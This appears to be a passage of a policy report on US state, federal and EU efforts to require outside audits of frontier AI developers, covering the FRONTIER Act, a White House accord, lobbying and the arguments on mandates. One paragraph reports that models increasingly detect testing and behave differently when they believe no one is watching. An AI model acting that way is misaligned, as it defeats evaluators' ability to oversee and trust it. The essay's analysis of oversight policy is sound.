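It isn't clear who, if anyone, asked for the audit clauses to be dropped. Companies and trade groups lobbied on both bills, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 within days of the final amendments, but that timing doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else requested the change. Sponsors may also drop a clause to win over a governor, reduce costs to the state or avoid another veto. For SB 1047, Anthropic's letter and Wiener's statement both document who wanted which changes.

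In an August 2025 letter about SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat AI developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had a testing agreement with the federal government or had signed the EU's AI code of practice. He did not object to testing itself.

Audits could still return in New York. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require developers to get a yearly report from a third-party verifier and, from 2029, to use only state-accredited verifiers. Introducing accreditation later is sensible because the verification industry barely exists yet and the state couldn't accredit it immediately.

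Two other California bills dealt more directly with the supply of auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill would have required developers to have their models audited, so a company could support both and still oppose mandatory audits.

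The EU went further than either state, at least on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which also calls for evaluation by qualified outsiders. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and couldn't find any. NPR therefore describes outside evaluation in Europe as a recommendation, not a requirement. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It objected to the code as a whole, so its refusal isn't clear evidence of its view on outside evaluation.

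### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft that would have required audits of the leading AI developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

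Overriding state law in this way is called preemption, and it drew more opposition than the audits did. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the clause to challenge state rules in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft for the same reason. It endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

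The sponsors introduced the narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its requirements increase with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when deploying it, or earlier.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it does.
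- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, that can see unredacted records at any time.

In the yearly audit, an auditor would check whether the company did what it promised in its framework. A company that promised little could pass easily. A verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier's assessment would be compulsory and would combine a model audit with a governance audit.

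Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million per day. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, or about 7% of revenue. That is a substantial penalty, though it would be a smaller share of revenue for the largest developers.

The bill doesn't require any model to pass an assessment before release. If verifiers find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on preliminary findings or 90 days on full ones. Anthropic's own draft would also make outside examination compulsory, with almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but the government would have to ask a judge before suspending a model.

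On 9 September, after the summer's incidents with its agents, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. A week later it supported the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments. Rubio-Licht describes this as backing the act, while the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* mentions only the audit measure. Amuse on X's commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, citing the Washington Examiner, says that OpenAI's lobbyists back regulatory provisions in the bill. The cautious reading is that OpenAI supports compulsory audits, but not necessarily the rest of the act.

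As introduced, the bill would also have given OpenAI the single national standard it had wanted since 2024. It bars states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this targets. OpenAI's support for this version therefore doesn't show whether it would have supported the audits without that benefit.

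Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the federal bill that would keep more protective state laws in force. The revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. If OpenAI still supports compulsory audits under a bill that keeps stricter state laws, that will be better evidence of its commitment than its statements in September.

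The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and it can't advance much before then. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its last action as referral to two House committees on 23 July. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which probably improves the chances of a successor bill. Still, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, a state lawmaker and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the head of a technology trade group expected only some movement.

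Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside audits alone aren't enough, and his American AI Security Act would have the government review the most advanced models. OpenAI has backed private verifiers, and Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators. Neither company has asked for a government examiner with the power to refuse a release, like the one Altman described in 2023.

### A pledge in place of a law

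The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Its June executive order set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026). When the plan leaked in May, Hatheway argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that companies shouldn't help design such a review.

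The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement. The one-page accord commits companies to monitor their models, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to have an independent committee of the board oversee it all. It made outside evaluation the declared policy of six large companies, including Meta and xAI, which had both done poorly on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index.

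But the accord barely specifies what the auditor must be able to do. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Both an auditor who reads a company's summary of its controls and METR's six people at Anthropic could meet its terms. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the signing but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

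No one has the job of enforcing the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* finds nothing that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord, and notes that Trump has ruled out federal regulation. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), or by around the start of February 2027.

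When the companies met the task force on 3 December, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though the audit need not be finished by then. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably point to evaluators they already work with, so the other four have more to do before the December deadline.

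The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed could become another voluntary scheme or one with legal force. Rubio-Licht traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation supervised by a federal agency. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body would need a law to give it those powers, because otherwise a company that disliked its test results could leave.

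### Lobbying and political money

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to its disclosures. These forms list the bills that lobbyists worked on but not which side they took, so they don't show whether a company lobbied for or against audits. Letters and public statements are better evidence of companies' positions, although companies may ask for something different in private.

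Campaign money is even harder to connect to audits. Election filings for 2025 show that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave about $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants a light national framework in place of state AI laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a similar sum. Early on, the group targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures don't cover most of the 2026 campaign.

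Brockman donated as a private individual and later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. He may see no contradiction, since the accord, unlike the RAISE Act, is voluntary. The version of the act that the legislature passed did not require audits, so spending against its author shows opposition to state regulation, not to outside testing itself.

### The case against mandates, and the replies

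Some leading AI researchers opposed SB 1047, so commercial interests probably don't explain all of the opposition. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, and would hurt academic research and open models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, wanted to regulate harmful applications rather than the general technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the bill would harm innovation to address speculative dangers.

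Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig backed the bill. In a joint letter, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and stressed that it didn't create a licensing system or require anyone's permission to release a model. Russell had also taken part in the 2023 specialist survey, so at least one of its respondents supported making the norm law.

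Immature tests are probably the best reason to hesitate about making testing compulsory. A law can turn a weak test into an official standard, and a company that passes gets a certificate that may mean very little. The problem may be getting worse, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard.

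Supporters can reply that a law can guarantee time, access and publication without prescribing particular tests, which lets the methods improve. Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and better science alone won't change that. Waiting could also delay the science, since evaluators need access to real models to learn what works.

The FRONTIER Act shows how difficult this is. It considers mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, and an attack using it would do $100 billion in damage. If "risk" means probability times damage, the model is acceptable as long as the chance of such an attack stays below 10%, which most people would consider far too high. Nobody can currently estimate that chance reliably. The federal rules that would follow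 the bill could set a stricter standard, but Schruers has a point that somebody must define it.

The industry also objects to conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A developer offering one product nationwide could face several definitions of a frontier model and several reporting deadlines. If three states required separate audits, evaluators, who are already scarce, might do similar work three times.

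CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of all kinds, so it is of little use for judging what audits would cost.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied at the panel that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. That would address most of the complaint about conflicting rules, but it wouldn't please a company that mainly wants weaker ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, defends state action partly because Congress has done so little. His own bill to make developers publish safety plans died in February after the White House called it "unfixable".

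Confidentiality is a more practical concern. A verifier who can see unredacted records at any time might learn the designs a company most wants to protect, and so might a spy who hacked the verifier's computers. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by licensing verifiers and letting companies redact published audits. Accountants and drug regulators also see valuable secrets, so confidentiality seems a better argument for strict rules on handling secrets than for having no audits. But a stolen frontier model could do far more damage than a company's stolen accounts, and a small nonprofit may struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

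The last major objection is that rules written for the largest companies will also burden smaller ones, which can't spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, raised a similar concern in 2025, that the RAISE Act's fines could endanger smaller firms. Bores and his co-sponsor replied that the bill applied only to the largest developers.

The thresholds in these bills address much of the objection. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a start-up would face no compulsory audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years. However, the bill counts the computing power used to train an original model as well as any later fine-tuning, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large open model might be classed as a frontier developer at the bill's lowest level. It would then only have to publish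 reports and disclose incidents.

A shortage of verifiers could hurt even well-funded newcomers. Amuse on X argues that if only a few organisations get licences, they could become a bottleneck that favours established companies. The bill requires a yearly government study of the verification market, which may reveal a shortage but wouldn't fix it. Because models don't need a verifier's approval before release, a backlog would at first delay oversight more than products. The danger would be much greater if a law required an audit before release.

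Companies would also still choose and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. Fiefia said Utah's lawmakers are considering how to prevent the resulting conflicts of interest without expanding government. A public body could assign auditors to companies and collect the fees, but that would give the state a larger role, which he wants to avoid.

### Three explanations

Specialists endorse audits almost unanimously, yet several companies have lobbied against bills that would require them. One explanation is that people can support a practice without wanting the law to require it. This fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2024, when it invited outsiders to test its models while opposing SB 1047. It also fits the accord, an unenforceable document in which six companies accepted outside auditors. Ng and Li show that a person can take safety seriously and still think a particular law would do more harm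 than good.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because some companies have endorsed laws. Altman asked for compulsory audits in 2023, Anthropic accepted them in SB 1047, and OpenAI supported them in the FRONTIER Act. The companies seem to object less to compulsion than to state regulators, liability and government power over releases. The 2023 survey didn't cover any of these directly, though notifying a state actor was one of the less popular ideas, even among specialists.

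Another explanation is that firms fear acting alone. A company that delays a release for a thorough audit loses customers to one that doesn't, so it may want audits only if its rivals must have them too. This fits Anthropic's decision to stop promising unilateral pauses, OpenAI's call for national rules and the discussions about a common standards body.

The fear of acting alone doesn't explain the opposition to SB 1047 well. The bill would have bound every large developer that did business in California, including all of OpenAI's main American rivals, so a company with only that fear should have welcomed it. The explanation still works if the feared rivals are Chinese, since no American law can make a company in China slow down its training. Altman's 2025 warning about losing America's lead is consistent with this, but the same concern would apply equally to the national rules that OpenAI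 now supports.

Perhaps the people who endorse audits aren't the people who set company policy. The staff letter on SB 1047 is the best evidence, because some of its signatories worked for companies that had opposed the bill. OpenAI's two letters on California's bills came from its chief strategy officer and its head of global affairs, who have to consider investors, legal risk and relations with government as well as safety. Their job titles are weak evidence by themselves, because companies rarely let researchers write to governors on their behalf.

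Amodei worked on AI safety research before he founded Anthropic, and he signed the company's cautious letter in favour of SB 1047 himself. Anthropic's positions on audits have generally been closer to the specialists' than OpenAI's or Meta's. One company isn't enough to show that a background in safety research explains the difference, and Anthropic may also expect strict rules to suit its business, a motive that 43% of Americans suspect behind the industry's proposals in general.

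OpenAI's recent record is harder to explain by the influence of safety staff. The company endorsed compulsory outside assessment in mid-September 2026, and about two weeks later it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked closely with outside evaluators. Nothing suggests that its safety staff had gained power in the meantime. More plausible reasons for its change of position are the attack on Hugging Face, the prospect of stricter state laws and public pressure, but the public record doesn't show which mattered most.
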